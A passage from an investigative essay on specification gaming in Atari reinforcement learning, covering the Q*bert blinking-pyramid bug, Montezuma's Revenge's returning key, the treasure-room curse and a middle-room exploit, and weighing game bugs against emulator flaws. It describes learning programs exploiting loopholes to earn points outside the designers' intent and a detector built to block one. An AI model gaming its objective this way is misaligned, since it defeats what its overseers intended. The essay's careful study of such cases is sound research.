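The timing is a problem for this theory, however. Counting from 32 to 7 takes 25 steps, or about 0.4 seconds at one step per frame, which fits Sampson's "split second". But at that speed Coily would also go through his 14 states more than four times a second in normal play, which seems far too fast for the snake. A slower count would require a longer pause. The theory also doesn't explain the red Coily that ends the round, or why Q\*bert can climb only from blue cubes.

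### A memory trace that would settle it

ChildOfCv called the explanation "just theory", had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that shows the console's memory, and asked for a saved state from a glitched game. Nobody in LS650's thread supplied one, and nobody seems to have published a test since. Slocum's collection of disassemblies doesn't include Q\*bert, so it has no annotated listing of the code for $D0.

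The test would be quick for someone who can repeat Sampson's moves in a current version of Stella. The manual for Stella's *Integrated Debugger* describes a write trap, which stops the game whenever an instruction writes to a chosen address. The player would set a trap on $D0, then finish one round normally and one with the glitch. In the normal round, only the code that starts and runs the countdown should write to $D0. In the glitched round, the trap should also stop the game at the code that stores the positions of the falling objects, with Coily's row equal to 7. If only the countdown code writes to $D0 in the glitched round, the theory is wrong.

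Stella's debugger highlights a byte in red only when its value changes, so a player watching the screen would miss an instruction that writes the value already there. The trap catches that case, and the player can add a condition so that it ignores the countdown's normal instructions.

A rougher version is possible in ALE, which can report all 128 bytes of RAM after every step. JAXAtari's *RAMStateDeltas* displays them next to the game and marks the ones that have changed. At the end of a normal round, byte 80 should fall to zero. During the glitch it should keep returning to the same value, because Coily is stuck and his horizontal position no longer changes. This would show that something was resetting the countdown, but not which instruction. The older tool that JAXAtari's display is based on also lets the user edit memory. If ChildOfCv is right, the countdown should resume and the round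 should end when the user moves Coily back to row 6.

### Luring Coily off the pyramid

The search's other trick in Q\*bert, endlessly luring Coily the snake to his death, needed much less investigation. AtariProtos describes tricking Coily into a fatal jump as something a crafty player does. The odd part is doing it without a disk and without a net loss of lives.

The Atari Compendium credits the older version, the jump off the right side of the top cube, to Tom E. Swingle. FujiSkunk described the same jump in mckafka99's thread on 2 March 2018. Q\*bert appears to die, Coily follows, and the death doesn't count. FujiSkunk said it works every time. FujiSkunk also described a less reliable method, in which the player brings Coily up to the top cube and then hops down to the bottom, crossing back and forth over the gap down the middle of the pyramid. Eventually one of the snakes jumps off instead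 of following.

The program's jump from the left side of the second row is a variation on Swingle's. So the BBC was wrong about this jump when it said that no human had uncovered the program's "tricks", even if the exact spot was new.

The accounts differ on whether Q\*bert loses a life when he jumps. In the February 2018 paper by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, he does, but the points for Coily earn him another. Knight and Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* repeated this. The Atari Compendium and FujiSkunk say that he does not lose one.

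The players' version fits the scoring better. Coily is worth 500 points, so for each cycle of the loop to earn back the lost life, the game would have to award an extra life roughly every 500 points. Clearing the first pyramid, worth at least 3,625 points, would then earn seven lives, and anyone who had played a single round would have noticed. ALE reads the number of lives from memory along with the score, so logging one cycle would show whether the number drops.

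## Montezuma's Revenge: the reappearing key first blamed on the emulator

In July 2018 OpenAI presented a program that had scored more points in Montezuma's Revenge than any earlier learning program. In the video of its play, a key reappears, and the program uses it to take a route that its human teachers had not shown it. The program's two developers first blamed the emulator, whereas in the Q\*bert case the researchers had blamed the game and many players had suspected the emulator. Five months later, the two developers described the key's return as part of the game. They reported no test of either explanation.

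### Rooms, keys and doors

Parker Brothers published Montezuma's Revenge in 1984. AtariProtos' *Montezuma's Revenge* credits the original game to Robert Jaeger and the Atari 2600 version, an 8-kilobyte cartridge, to Wickstead Design. The player guides a treasure hunter named Panama Joe through a fortress of connected rooms. Skulls, snakes, spiders, lava, force fields and falls kill him. A torch lights the dark rooms, and a sword kills one creature. In the treasure room at the bottom, Joe has a few seconds to grab jewels before he drops through the floor into the next level.

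Pixelated Arcade describes *Montezuma's Revenge* as a game of nine levels and 99 rooms, but the Atari 2600 version is much smaller. On TASVideos, a site for recordings made with emulator tools, the player Lobsterzelda counts three levels. The enemies get faster with each level.

According to Lobsterzelda, Joe needs the key in the starting room to get out of it. The level has three more keys, and two locked doors stand between Joe and the treasure room, so the player needs the first key and any two of the others. AtariProtos describes doors that open only to a key of the right color, but Lobsterzelda worked out routes through all three levels and is probably the better guide here.

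### Why random play almost never scores

The first points in the game come from the key in the starting room. To reach it, Joe has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of success as a product:

p(key) = p(ladder 1) × p(rope) × p(ladder 2) × p(skull) × p(ladder 3)

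If a player moving at random had a one in ten chance of completing each of the five parts, it would complete all five once in 100,000 attempts. By Salimans and Chen's figure, random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, which at 15 steps per second is more than nine hours of play for one key.

A reinforcement learning program that never scores has no rewards to learn from. Some researchers had tried giving programs extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Salimans and Chen list two results from this approach, 3,705.5 and 6,600 points, both well short of a good human score.

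### Starting near the end

Salimans and Chen at OpenAI gave the program one recorded game, which removed most of the exploration. They played it themselves with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The recording lasts about 15 minutes and ends with 71,500 points. They described themselves as novices and noted that experts without such tools report scores more than ten times higher.

The recording served mainly as a supply of starting points. Because ALE can restore a saved state, a training game can begin at any moment of it. The method, now usually called the backward algorithm, works like this:

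1. Set a marker τ at the end of the recording.
2. Start many copies of the game, each from a moment chosen at random in a short stretch just before τ. The network has some memory of earlier frames, so each copy first replays the few recorded moves that lead up to its starting point.
3. Let the current policy play on from there. An attempt succeeds if it earns at least as many points as the humans earned from the same moment onwards.
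4. Use the points from all the attempts to improve the policy, with a standard RL method.
5. When at least 20 percent of attempts succeed, move τ a little earlier. Repeat until τ reaches the beginning of the game.

To learn to get the first key, the program starts right in front of it and only has to jump. Once it can do that reliably, it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope, and finally at the normal starting position. At every stage it has to learn only a short new stretch before it reaches a part it already knows.

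Salimans and Chen measured how many steps the backward algorithm saves in a toy problem. A walker must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row to reach the only reward, and one wrong choice sends it off a cliff. Starting from the beginning, a random walker needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward once. With the backward algorithm, it learns one choice at a time, and each choice takes a few attempts of at most N steps, so the total is on the order of N². For N = 20, that is a few hundred steps instead of about a million. OpenAI's July post, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), had called the growth linear, which is right for the number of attempts but not for the number of steps. The December paper also corrected this.

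Earlier researchers had started training games from recorded states without gradually moving the starting point earlier. Salimans and Chen found that the recording was of no real benefit without this gradual move.

### How the policy could leave the demonstrated route

Steps 3 and 4 use only points, and no step compares the program's moves with the human ones. Suppose the humans earned 5,000 points from some moment to the end of the recording. An attempt that leaves by a different door and earns 5,000 counts as a success, and training on one that earns 6,000 pushes the policy toward the new route.

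Other researchers were using imitation on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. One DeepMind system earned rewards for reaching the same situations as a player in a YouTube video, and another trained partly to make the moves in a recording more likely. Both methods pull a program towards the recorded route, even when a better one exists. Salimans and Chen acknowledged that these methods have the advantage of not needing to reset the game to a state partway through.

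One training detail that probably helped with the key in particular was the discount factor. OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the code release that went with the July post, gives a value between 0.999 and 0.9999, much closer to 1 than the common 0.99. At 15 steps per second, a reward one minute away keeps only about 0.01 percent of its value with 0.99, so it has almost no effect on what the program learns to do. The same reward keeps 41 percent of its value with 0.999 and 91 percent with 0.9999.

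The second is the saved states, each of which contains the whole memory of the game, including any clock that had been running since the humans took a key. A copy that started late in the recording could therefore find the key again by wandering into the right room soon after its start, without having to take a key, survive for minutes and come back. This is a guess, because Salimans and Chen did not describe how the detour arose, but it fits the timing. The key returned about three quarters of the way through the program's game, and the backward algorithm trains the last part first.

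The policy still had to try moves that the humans had not made. According to OpenAI, this took careful tuning. The policy had to act randomly enough to keep discovering alternatives, but not so randomly that its mistakes kept it from matching the human score.

### One successful run

The training ran 1,024 copies of the game on 128 graphics processors for two weeks and used about 50 billion frames. That is 26 years of play at normal speed and 250 times the customary 200 million frames.

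The final policy scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes, while the humans scored 71,500 in about 15. Salimans and Chen attributed the higher score to extra diamonds the program collected. The best earlier results in their comparison were 41,098 for the system that learned from YouTube and 29,384 for the one that learned from recorded moves. They warned that such comparisons are rough, because researchers added different amounts of randomness to their programs' moves.

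The account of the key comes from a single training run. Some runs failed to learn the game, and the one that succeeded needed a restart from a saved checkpoint halfway through, as OpenAI noted in the code release. Salimans and Chen had no computing time left to test how consistent the method was. The experiment doesn't show whether a second successful run would have used the key.

They did test how well the policy coped with small disturbances:

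| Change to the test game | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 74,500 |
| 0 to 30 idle steps at the start | Most games still reached at least 71,500 |
| Sticky actions with probability 0.25 | 10,000 on average |
| A random action with probability 0.01 per step | 8,400 on average |

The idle steps that ruined most of the Q\*bert program's games did little harm here. During training, this policy had started from many slightly different moments and chosen its moves with some randomness, so it had practised recovering from small differences. Random actions throughout the game did more harm. A 12-minute game contains about 10,800 choices, so a 1 percent chance of a random action at each choice produces about a hundred of them, and a single bad jump is fatal in this game. A policy that averages 10,000 points usually dies early and probably seldom survives until the key returns.

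### From emulator flaw to game feature

In OpenAI's video, which runs at double speed, the key reappears at 4:25, or 8 minutes and 50 seconds into the game. In the code release, OpenAI wrote that the program "learns to exploit a flaw in the emulator" to make the key reappear, and that this does not happen in the recorded human game.

In the December paper, Salimans and Chen described the same moment as "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and said that enough time has to pass before it happens. They did not say how much time, how they had found out, or why they had dropped the emulator explanation. The code release still has the old wording. OpenAI last changed the release on 22 November 2018, shortly before the paper appeared, and marked it as an archive that would receive no updates.

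Blaming the emulator was an understandable first guess. The two researchers had recorded 71,500 points in the game without noticing that the key returned, and they couldn't explain it when their program found it. But they had just called themselves novices, so their surprise was weak evidence of a flaw in the emulator.

In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan called the key's return "a feature of the game, not a bug" and identified the key as the one in the first room, whereas Salimans and Chen had mentioned only "a key". They trained policies with the backward algorithm on recordings that their own search program produced. Some of the highest-scoring policies go back and forth between the first room and a neighboring one until the key returns, instead of crossing the level to fetch distant keys. This sometimes lets them finish a level sooner.

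With sticky actions on, these policies averaged 196,312 points over ten training runs, about twice the 98,249 average of the search program's recordings, and the best run reached 263,111. The key's return therefore does not depend on hitting an exact frame, whereas the blinking pyramid seems to. It also did not depend on anything peculiar to OpenAI's one successful run.

None of this rules out an emulator flaw. Both groups played through ALE, which most probably still contains the same old Stella code, so the 2026 result amounts to a replay in the same emulator. As evidence that the key's return is a feature, Mhammedi and Cohan cite Salimans and Chen and add one argument of their own.

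### Does the game need the key to come back?

According to that argument, certain levels require the first room's key several times, so a player sometimes has to wait for it to reappear. If this is right, the programmer almost certainly meant the key to return, because nobody could finish those levels otherwise.

Lobsterzelda's recording on TASVideos makes the claim doubtful as it stands. It reaches the third treasure room in about three minutes, and the player says each level takes the first key and two others, so none of the three levels needs the first room's key twice on that route. Mhammedi and Cohan do not name the levels they mean. They may mean what happens after the third level, or the position their policies were in after using keys elsewhere.

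A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. A player who uses keys on the wrong doors could run out before reaching the treasure room, and the game would then be impossible to finish unless a key returned. Making the first key reappear is a simple way to prevent this, since it requires only a timer and a place to put the key. That would give the programmer a reason to include the feature, even though a player who plans well never needs it.

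The way the key returns also suggests that the game's own code is responsible. The key appears in its proper place, and the player can pick it up and use it. An error in emulating the processor or timer would have to produce exactly that result without disturbing the rest of the game, including the force fields and the short time allowed in the treasure room, which also depend on timing. An emulator flaw is therefore unlikely. A bug in the game is harder to rule out, because the program might restore the key by accident when it reuses memory.

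### What players wrote down

Players' descriptions of the game do not settle the question. AtariProtos explains the keys and doors without mentioning that a key can return. Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge* lists oddities such as an exit made unreachable by an invisible wall and the possibility of finishing without the torch, but it doesn't mention the returning key either. Players may have left it out because they considered it an ordinary rule or, just as plausibly, because they never noticed it.

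Lobsterzelda's notes don't mention the key reappearing, but they come from a player trying to finish as fast as possible. The key came back almost nine minutes into the program's game. The wait may have been shorter, since the program could have taken the key at any earlier point, but a three-minute run leaves little time for the key to return.

Neither research group cites the game's manual, a disassembly or a test on a real console, and nobody else seems to have published such evidence about the key. The console test would be far easier than it was for Q\*bert because no move has to fall on a particular frame. A player with the original cartridge could take the first key, leave the room, wait somewhere safe and go back every minute. If the key reappeared, the emulator would not be the cause.

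The two remaining explanations are a bug and an undocumented feature. Telling them apart requires the same kind of debugger trap as testing the Q\*bert theory, but set on the byte that records whether the key is in the room. If the trap stops the game in a routine that counts time and then restores the key, the programmer intended the key to return.

### How catalogues recorded the key

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains the best-known list of cases in which a program meets the letter of its objective but misses the intention. *Specification gaming examples in AI* introduced it as a master list that combines several scattered collections. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list posted online by someone else, the entry on the key repeats OpenAI's explanation that a flaw in the emulator made it reappear. A note in brackets adds that the key's return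 may be an intentional feature of the game and links to a Hacker News discussion. The entry cites the July post, not the December paper in which Salimans and Chen had changed their minds.

In the same copy, the entry on luring Coily off the pyramid in Q\*bert also still gives the extra life as the reason, an explanation that Chrabaszcz and colleagues later withdrew.

Whether the key's return is an emulator fault or a feature of the game matters more than the same question does for Coily. If the emulator was at fault, the program found a loophole that exists only in the researchers' software. If the return is a feature, the program learned a rule of the game that the researchers did not know and used it to get through the fortress. That would hardly count as missing the researchers' intention, so the entry would not belong on the list.

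*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published by Lehman, Clune and colleagues in 2020, presents 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions. It covers only evolutionary methods, so it excludes programs that learned by RL. Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among its authors, probably because of their Q\*bert experiment, since the organizers gave authorship to the people behind each chosen anecdote.

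Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), including Krakovna, extended the idea to other kinds of AI in *AI Finds A Way*. The introduction does not mention the key. Of the 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts by the scientists involved, and one aim was to check the stories' historical accuracy. First-hand accounts are a good safeguard against stories that change in the retelling. They offer less protection against a mistake like the one about the key, because the emulator explanation also came first-hand from the people who had trained the program, and they were guessing.

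### No confirmed exploit of an Atari emulator

The reappearing key is most likely a feature and the blinking pyramid is a game bug, so neither of the two famous cases from 2018 involves an emulator flaw. There appears to be no confirmed case of a learning program gaining points from an error in an Atari 2600 emulator. In the copy of Krakovna's list, the entries on Q\*bert, Elevator Action and Road Runner concern the games themselves. Those on Hero, Pong and Private Eye concern a reward model, a second network that researchers had trained to judge the program's play. In a similar entry on Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model rewarded a move that only looked like grabbing the key.

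Learning programs do exploit errors in other kinds of simulation. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a 1998 program for landing aircraft that applied forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero. In another case, simulated soft robots sank into the floor between two time steps and gained free energy when the simulator pushed them out.

Such errors are probably easier to find than emulator flaws. A physics simulator approximates continuous motion, and the approximation gets worse at extreme speeds and forces, which an optimizing program can try. An Atari emulator instead has to reproduce a limited set of instructions exactly. A mistake in one of them often breaks a game in a way any player can see, as when Summer Games hung in early versions of Stella, and the developers fix it.

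Confirmed emulator flaws are also lacking partly because there has been little checking for them. Both research groups in 2018 noticed a problem only because something looked strange on the screen. A flaw that let a program get past an enemy slightly more often than the real console allows would raise the program's score without looking odd in the video.

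## Montezuma's Revenge: two rooms that give points without end

Montezuma's Revenge has two rooms where a player can keep scoring without ever finishing the level. Players had described the trick in the treasure room before a learning program found it. Mhammedi and Cohan's search program revealed the trick in the middle room in 2026, and its cause is unknown.

### The treasure room

AtariProtos describes Joe's fall through the floor of the treasure room as Montezuma's curse. Players, however, use "curse" for a trick that prevents the fall. According to the Atari Compendium, which credits the trick to Enrique Rodriguez, the player has to push against the right side of the room, where Joe came in, until the music stops. Joe can then collect treasure forever, but he can never leave the room. At 1,000 points a jewel, the player needs at most a thousand jewels to roll the score counter over at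 1 million.

Nobody seems to have published the cause. Since the trick depends on the moment when the music stops, the game probably runs the code that drops Joe only once, at the end of the tune. Pushing against the wall may put him in a position that this code doesn't cover. The Atari Compendium doesn't specify whether Rodriguez used a console or an emulator, but the trick needs only a joystick. It is most likely a game bug, because a programmer hiding a bonus in the room is unlikely to have trapped the player there.

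### How Go-Explore found the curse

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, described a search program from Uber AI Labs that ran into the curse without any hint from its developers. Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a gray picture of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens with the same picture as one situation. For each situation it visits, it archives the score, the moves that led there and a saved state of the game. It then repeatedly picks a situation from the archive, restores its saved state and takes 100 random actions from there. It adds any new situation to the archive, and replaces the stored version of a known one if it gets there with more points, or with the same points in fewer moves.

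Go-Explore's random actions suit the trick well. At each step the program repeats its previous action with probability 0.95, so it holds the joystick in one direction for about 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, on average. If the player has to push right for three seconds (45 steps), the program has about a 10 percent chance (0.95⁴⁴) of holding right that long once it starts. A program that chose a new random action at every step would practically never do it.

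The archive then keeps the search in the room. Each extra jewel raises the score while the room looks much the same, so the archive replaces the saved situation with the higher-scoring one, and the next attempt starts with one more jewel collected. Each replacement also resets the counts of how often the search has picked that situation. Without the reset, these counts would steer the search to other situations.

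Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times for 1.2 billion frames each. It finished the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring path used the curse. They recognized the curse from the Atari Compendium's list and called it a "little-known bug". They pointed out that game companies could use such searches to find bugs before release.

They next trained policies on the best paths with the backward algorithm. To keep the policies from learning to sit in the treasure room, they first discarded every path that had not reached the highest level in its run's archive. A cursed player can't leave the room, so a path that reached level 2 can't have used the curse in level 1. The rule would miss a path that used the curse in the treasure room of the highest level, but few runs can have got that far, since only one finished level 2.

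The policies trained on the remaining paths averaged 43,763 points. The searches averaged 57,439, which almost certainly includes points from the curse. Forty-three of the 100 runs never finished the first level, so the other 57 must have averaged far more than 57,439, which is hard to do in one level without the curse.

In another version of the experiment, Ecoffet and colleagues grouped the situations by Joe's position, the room, the level and the rooms where he had found his keys. The search mostly picked situations from the highest level it had reached. None of the highest-scoring paths used the curse, so the researchers needed no filter. The runs finished 9.1 levels on average and scored 148,220 points. A treasure room on an old level still had endless jewels, but the search rarely went back to it.

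### The later paper and two faults in ALE

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) presented an improved Go-Explore. The main text doesn't mention the curse, but a change in the scoring probably removed most of its effect. The new version counts a score only when the game ends and takes training paths only from finished games. If nothing in the treasure room can kill Joe, a cursed game ends only at the time limit of 400,000 frames, after almost two hours of play. The search without level numbers averaged 24,758 points, less than half the earlier figure, although each run had 2 billion frames instead of 1.2 billion. Other changes to the method may have contributed to the drop.

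In the same paper, Ecoffet and colleagues attribute two faults to ALE. One is the score rollover, also found in Asterix, that keeps a program's total below 1 million. They corrected it before comparing their policies with the human record of 1.2 million.

Go-Explore's searches averaged 999,975 points in Q\*bert, the largest multiple of 25 below 1 million. This suggests that the game's score counter rolls over at 1 million, which could also have capped scores in the blinking-pyramid games.

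The other fault resembles the curse. In ALE, a player on the last life can't go on to the next level. Ecoffet and colleagues write that this doesn't happen in the original game. If they are right, the cause is in ALE or its emulator, not the cartridge. A program that stops advancing at the end of a level in ALE may have been stopped by this fault instead of the curse, and the first thing to check would be how many lives it had left.

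### A search that follows the leader

The search that found the middle-room bug is Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), the program of cloned game copies that Mhammedi and Cohan presented in 2026. For Montezuma's Revenge they used four groups of 32 copies. Each group works as follows:

1. Every copy picks a random action and holds it for 5 to 15 steps, which is between a third of a second and a second. At each step there is a 20 percent chance that it plays some other random action instead. A copy stops early if it scores or loses a life, and losing a life counts as death.
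2. The leader is the living copy with the most points. If several copies are level, the one in the least familiar situation leads.
3. Each dead copy becomes a clone of the leader, while the other living copies carry on from where they are. If all 32 have died, they go back to states saved a little earlier.
4. After 10 to 20 rounds of steps 1 to 3, the whole group becomes clones of its leader. A group with fewer points than the best leader of any group then restarts from that leader's state.

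GowU measures familiarity with two neural networks. One has fixed random parameters and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other trains to predict those numbers from the screens that the copies visit. Its error is small for screens like those it has trained on and large for new ones, so a large error marks an unfamiliar situation.

This measure usually determines the leader, because points are so rare in Montezuma's Revenge that the copies tend to have the same score. When Mhammedi and Cohan instead chose the leader at random from the survivors, the search did not finish the first level.

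### The jump that uses up a key

The bug occurs in what Mhammedi and Cohan call the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. They illustrate it with five frames:

- In the first frame, Joe is on the rope on the right-hand side of the room.
- In the next three, he jumps to the left and gets closer to the platform where the skull rolls back and forth.
- In the last, he touches the platform. If he is carrying a key, the key disappears and the score goes up.

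If these are consecutive observations, which are four game frames apart, the whole sequence takes about a quarter of a second.

Joe normally loses a key and earns points when he opens a locked door. Here, landing on a platform has the same kind of effect. One jump earns few points and uses up a useful key, but the key in the first room reappears after a while, so Joe can fetch it, return to the rope and jump again as often as he likes.

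### How ranking by points traps the search

A simplified example shows why GowU can't get out of this loop. Picking up a key gives 100 points and opening a door gives 300. Mhammedi and Cohan don't state the reward for the jump, so assume it is also 300. Suppose all the copies are in the middle room with 5,000 points and one key each, and the next useful door is 30 seconds away.

Copy A sets off for the door. Copy B jumps from the rope and lands on the platform with 5,300 points and no key, and B now leads its group. A may continue for a while, but a group resets after at most 20 rounds of 15 steps (300 steps, or 20 seconds), and A becomes a clone of B before it reaches the door. The other three groups still have 5,000 points, so they restart from B's state too. All 128 copies now have 5,300 points, and none can open the door.

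The search keeps looking for unfamiliar situations until a copy happens to enter the first room after the key has returned. Picking up the key brings that copy's score to 5,400 and makes it the leader. Soon every copy is carrying a key again, and the platform is still closer than the door. The next jump brings the score to 5,700. Each cycle adds 400 points and leaves Joe at the same stage of the level.

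Unfamiliarity can't break the loop because GowU uses it only to settle ties in score. A copy with 5,300 points in a room the search has visited thousands of times outranks a copy with 5,200 points in a room it has never seen. GowU also doesn't estimate what a key could earn later. Using the key at the door would have brought the same 300 points and opened the way to the rest of the level.

### The detector

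Mhammedi and Cohan's remedy is a test that runs whenever a copy earns points. It looks only at the screen, in two steps.

The first step checks the room. It cuts a square of 20 by 20 pixels from a part of the screen that looks different in every other room, and compares it with stored squares from the middle room on several levels. The measure is the ordinary Euclidean distance,

d = √((x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + … + (x₄₀₀ − r₄₀₀)²)

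where the x values are the pixels on the screen and the r values are those of the stored square. If d is below a small threshold, Joe is in the middle room.

The second step checks for the jump. It compares consecutive frames among the last four, using only the area around the rope, and finds the largest change in any pixel. A change above a threshold means that something there moved suddenly, as Joe does when he jumps off the rope.

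If both checks succeed, the search marks the copy as dead, even though Joe is alive and has just scored. A dead copy can't be the leader, so the next redistribution overwrites it with a clone of a copy that didn't use the bug.

The detector never checks whether a key has disappeared, so it would also kill a copy that earned another reward in the same place during a sudden movement. Such a false alarm normally loses the search one copy out of 128. A missed jump does much more harm, because the copy that made it can become the leader of all four groups. It therefore makes sense to set the thresholds so that the detector errs toward false alarms.

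Mhammedi and Cohan present their results as the best achieved without game-specific knowledge. That description needs a qualification here, because the detector contains pictures of one room in one game. The detector doesn't guide the search, but without it the search might have spent its time in the loop. Mhammedi and Cohan don't report GowU's score without the detector.

### What the scores include

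GowU's average of 98,249 points comes from 100 runs of 400 million frames with the detector on. The average was 48,444 after the first 100 million frames and rose more slowly after that. The two groups of researchers handled the bugs differently:

| Result | Average score | Treasure-room curse | Middle-room bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore's search (2019, no level numbers) | 57,439 | Almost certainly included | Not mentioned |
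| Policies trained on its paths | 43,763 | Filter on the training paths | Not mentioned |
| GowU's search | 98,249 | No filter described | Detector on |
| Policies trained on its paths | 196,312 | Filter on the test games | No filter described |

Mhammedi and Cohan call the curse "well-known". When they tested the trained policies, they discarded any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. A cursed player has nothing to do but collect jewels, so nearly every cursed game would reach 30 unless it ended first.

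They describe no such filter for the search, but the spread of the scores suggests the curse played little part there. Each of the 128 copies had about 3 million frames, or more than 14 hours of play, so a run that triggered the curse early would have had time to reach 1 million points. One such run among the 100 would push the standard deviation above 90,000, but the published standard deviation is 18,102. Perhaps a group reset overwrote the copies that pushed against the wall, because they had fallen behind those already collecting jewels.

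### Do the trained policies use the middle-room bug?

Mhammedi and Cohan don't say. They trained the policies only on the game's own rewards, without the search's extra signals, which include the detector. During training, a policy that jumped from the rope with a key would have received the points. They also clipped the rewards, so the jump earned the same reward as a jewel. Some of their best policies already wait near the first room for the key to return, which is half of the loop.

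Other parts of the training discourage use of the bug. If the detector worked, the paths from the search should not contain it. The backward algorithm also requires a policy to match the points that the path earns up to a later moment, and a policy that wastes a key may be unable to open the door that leads to those points.

The size of the scores also makes it unlikely that the bug accounts for most of them. The policies scored about 98,000 points more than the searches. At 400 points a cycle, the loop would have to run about 245 times to produce that difference, which would take four hours at one cycle a minute. If the limit of 400,000 frames that Ecoffet and colleagues used also applied here, a cycle could last no more than 27 seconds, including the wait for the key. Mhammedi and Cohan's explanation, that the returning key makes levels faster, is more plausible as the main reason, though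 an occasional jump for extra points remains possible.

They could settle the matter by running their existing detector on the 500 games in which they tested each chosen policy, to see how often the policies collect the reward.

### Game bug or emulator flaw?

Mhammedi and Cohan call the jump a bug in Montezuma's Revenge, but all their evidence comes from ALE. Their appendix on the jump gives no cause and reports no tests on a console or in a second emulator.

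The symptoms suggest that the game runs its door-opening code when Joe lands on the platform. One possible cause involves the console's video chip, which records when two objects on the screen overlap but distinguishes only a few types of object. If the game draws doors and platforms as the same type, contact with either could register the same way. The program would then also need to check Joe's room or position, and a missing or faulty check would be a game bug. The emulator would be at fault if it reported a contact that the real chip would not. This explanation is a guess, and the game may not detect doors this way.

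An easy first check would be the number of points the jump gives. If it is exactly the number given for opening a door, the door code is the likely cause. A person could also test the jump on a console by taking a key to the middle room, jumping from the rope to the skull's platform and watching the score. This takes a single jump, whereas the blinking pyramid in Q\*bert required players to copy a whole round of moves. The search found the jump with sticky actions on, so it probably doesn't depend on one exact frame. A few failed attempts would prove little, because the published frames don't show exactly where on the rope Joe has to be.

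The jump is more likely a game bug than an emulator flaw. Mhammedi and Cohan report it in the middle room of every level, and the jump changes only the key and the score, as a door does. An error in emulating the chip would probably cause problems in other rooms too. But this is weaker evidence than Glen Sampson's video of the blinking pyramid on his own console.

### Was it really undocumented?

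Mhammedi and Cohan describe the bug as "previously undocumented", and nothing in the players' notes contradicts this. The Atari Compendium's list of oddities doesn't include a disappearing key, and Ecoffet and colleagues did not mention the jump when they discussed the curse at length in 2019.

The closest match in players' records is a 2010 comment on Atarimania, a website that catalogues Atari games. A visitor named Brian wrote that Joe gets stuck at the top of the screen when he enters the room to get the torch. This is probably the same room, but the fault is different, since Brian mentions neither a key nor points. He commented on the page for a Brazilian edition of the cartridge, so his report may not apply to the version in ALE.

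These records are short, and a missing entry doesn't prove that no player ever saw the bug. A player who landed on the platform and lost a key might have blamed the skull, or not noticed the loss until the next locked door. Unless they knew that the first room's key comes back, they would also have had no reason to try the jump again.

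## Could other algorithms have found these bugs?

Some reports in 2018 attributed the discovery of the blinking pyramid to the type of algorithm. The technology blog Geeks Are Sexy wrote that the bug was apparently found only because the program was not using reinforcement learning. It also claimed that an evolution strategy explores every possible sequence of moves, which no program could do. Inverse drew a similar contrast with standard reinforcement learning. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made the more modest claim that evolution strategies learn to exploit some games and do much better there, but get stuck with poor solutions in others.

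Algorithms other than evolution strategies found bugs in Montezuma's Revenge. RL from a human recording found the returning key, and searches with saved states found the treasure-room curse and the middle-room bug. The remaining question is whether RL would have missed the bug in Q\*bert.

### Reaching, counting and keeping

An exploit shows up in a program's final play only if the program gets into the triggering situation at least once, the extra points affect the training, and the training preserves the behavior until the program can repeat it.

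Reaching the bug in Q\*bert takes some skill, because the program must first clear a pyramid. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) shows how much skill can matter. The researchers planted artificial bugs in Ms. Pac-Man and in CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. A program that moved at random rarely hit the bugs in 1,000 games, partly because it lost quickly. RL programs that could play the games found them more often.

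Skill also has a drawback, because a trained program tends to repeat what it knows. RL programs usually add some random moves, but these can knock a program off a long route, which Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment. If 1 percent of moves are random and the route takes 300 steps (20 seconds), the program finishes it without a random move only about 5 percent of the time. An evolution strategy instead makes random changes to the network's parameters, so each copy can play strangely but consistently for a whole game.

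A glitch that earns no points, such as games getting stuck in ALE, doesn't affect what a program learns to seek. The Q\*bert bug gives many points almost immediately, which suits RL. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives four steps after the pause keeps 96 percent of its value. The moves that set up the positions are harder to learn, because a move made 20 seconds before the blinking starts gets only about 5 percent of the credit.

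The methods differ most in how they keep a behavior once they have found it. An evolution strategy discards its copies after each generation. DQN and its descendants store past moves in a memory and train on them repeatedly. Some use prioritized replay, training more often on moves whose results the network predicted badly. A sudden, large gain in points is such a result, so one lucky game could influence the network many times.

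A search that saves states doesn't have to learn anything to keep its discovery, because it can restore the moment when the pyramid began to blink. But it doesn't produce a policy. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a busy highway. By restoring the robot's position after each bit of progress, a search could piece together a lucky crossing that no policy could repeat in different traffic.

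| Method | Reaching the situation | Counting the points | Keeping the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | Each copy plays a whole game in its own way | Only the final score counts | Easily lost unless several copies succeed |
| RL from the start of the game | Random moves around the current policy | Each reward counts as it arrives | Better if the program stores and replays past moves |
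| RL from demonstration states | Easy if the recording passes close by, otherwise no easier | Same as above, but the program must also match the recording's score | Good, because it practices from many nearby starts |
| Search with saved states | Can continue from any state it has stored | A higher score wins at once | The state is safe, but there is no policy |

### The other evolution strategy in Freiburg

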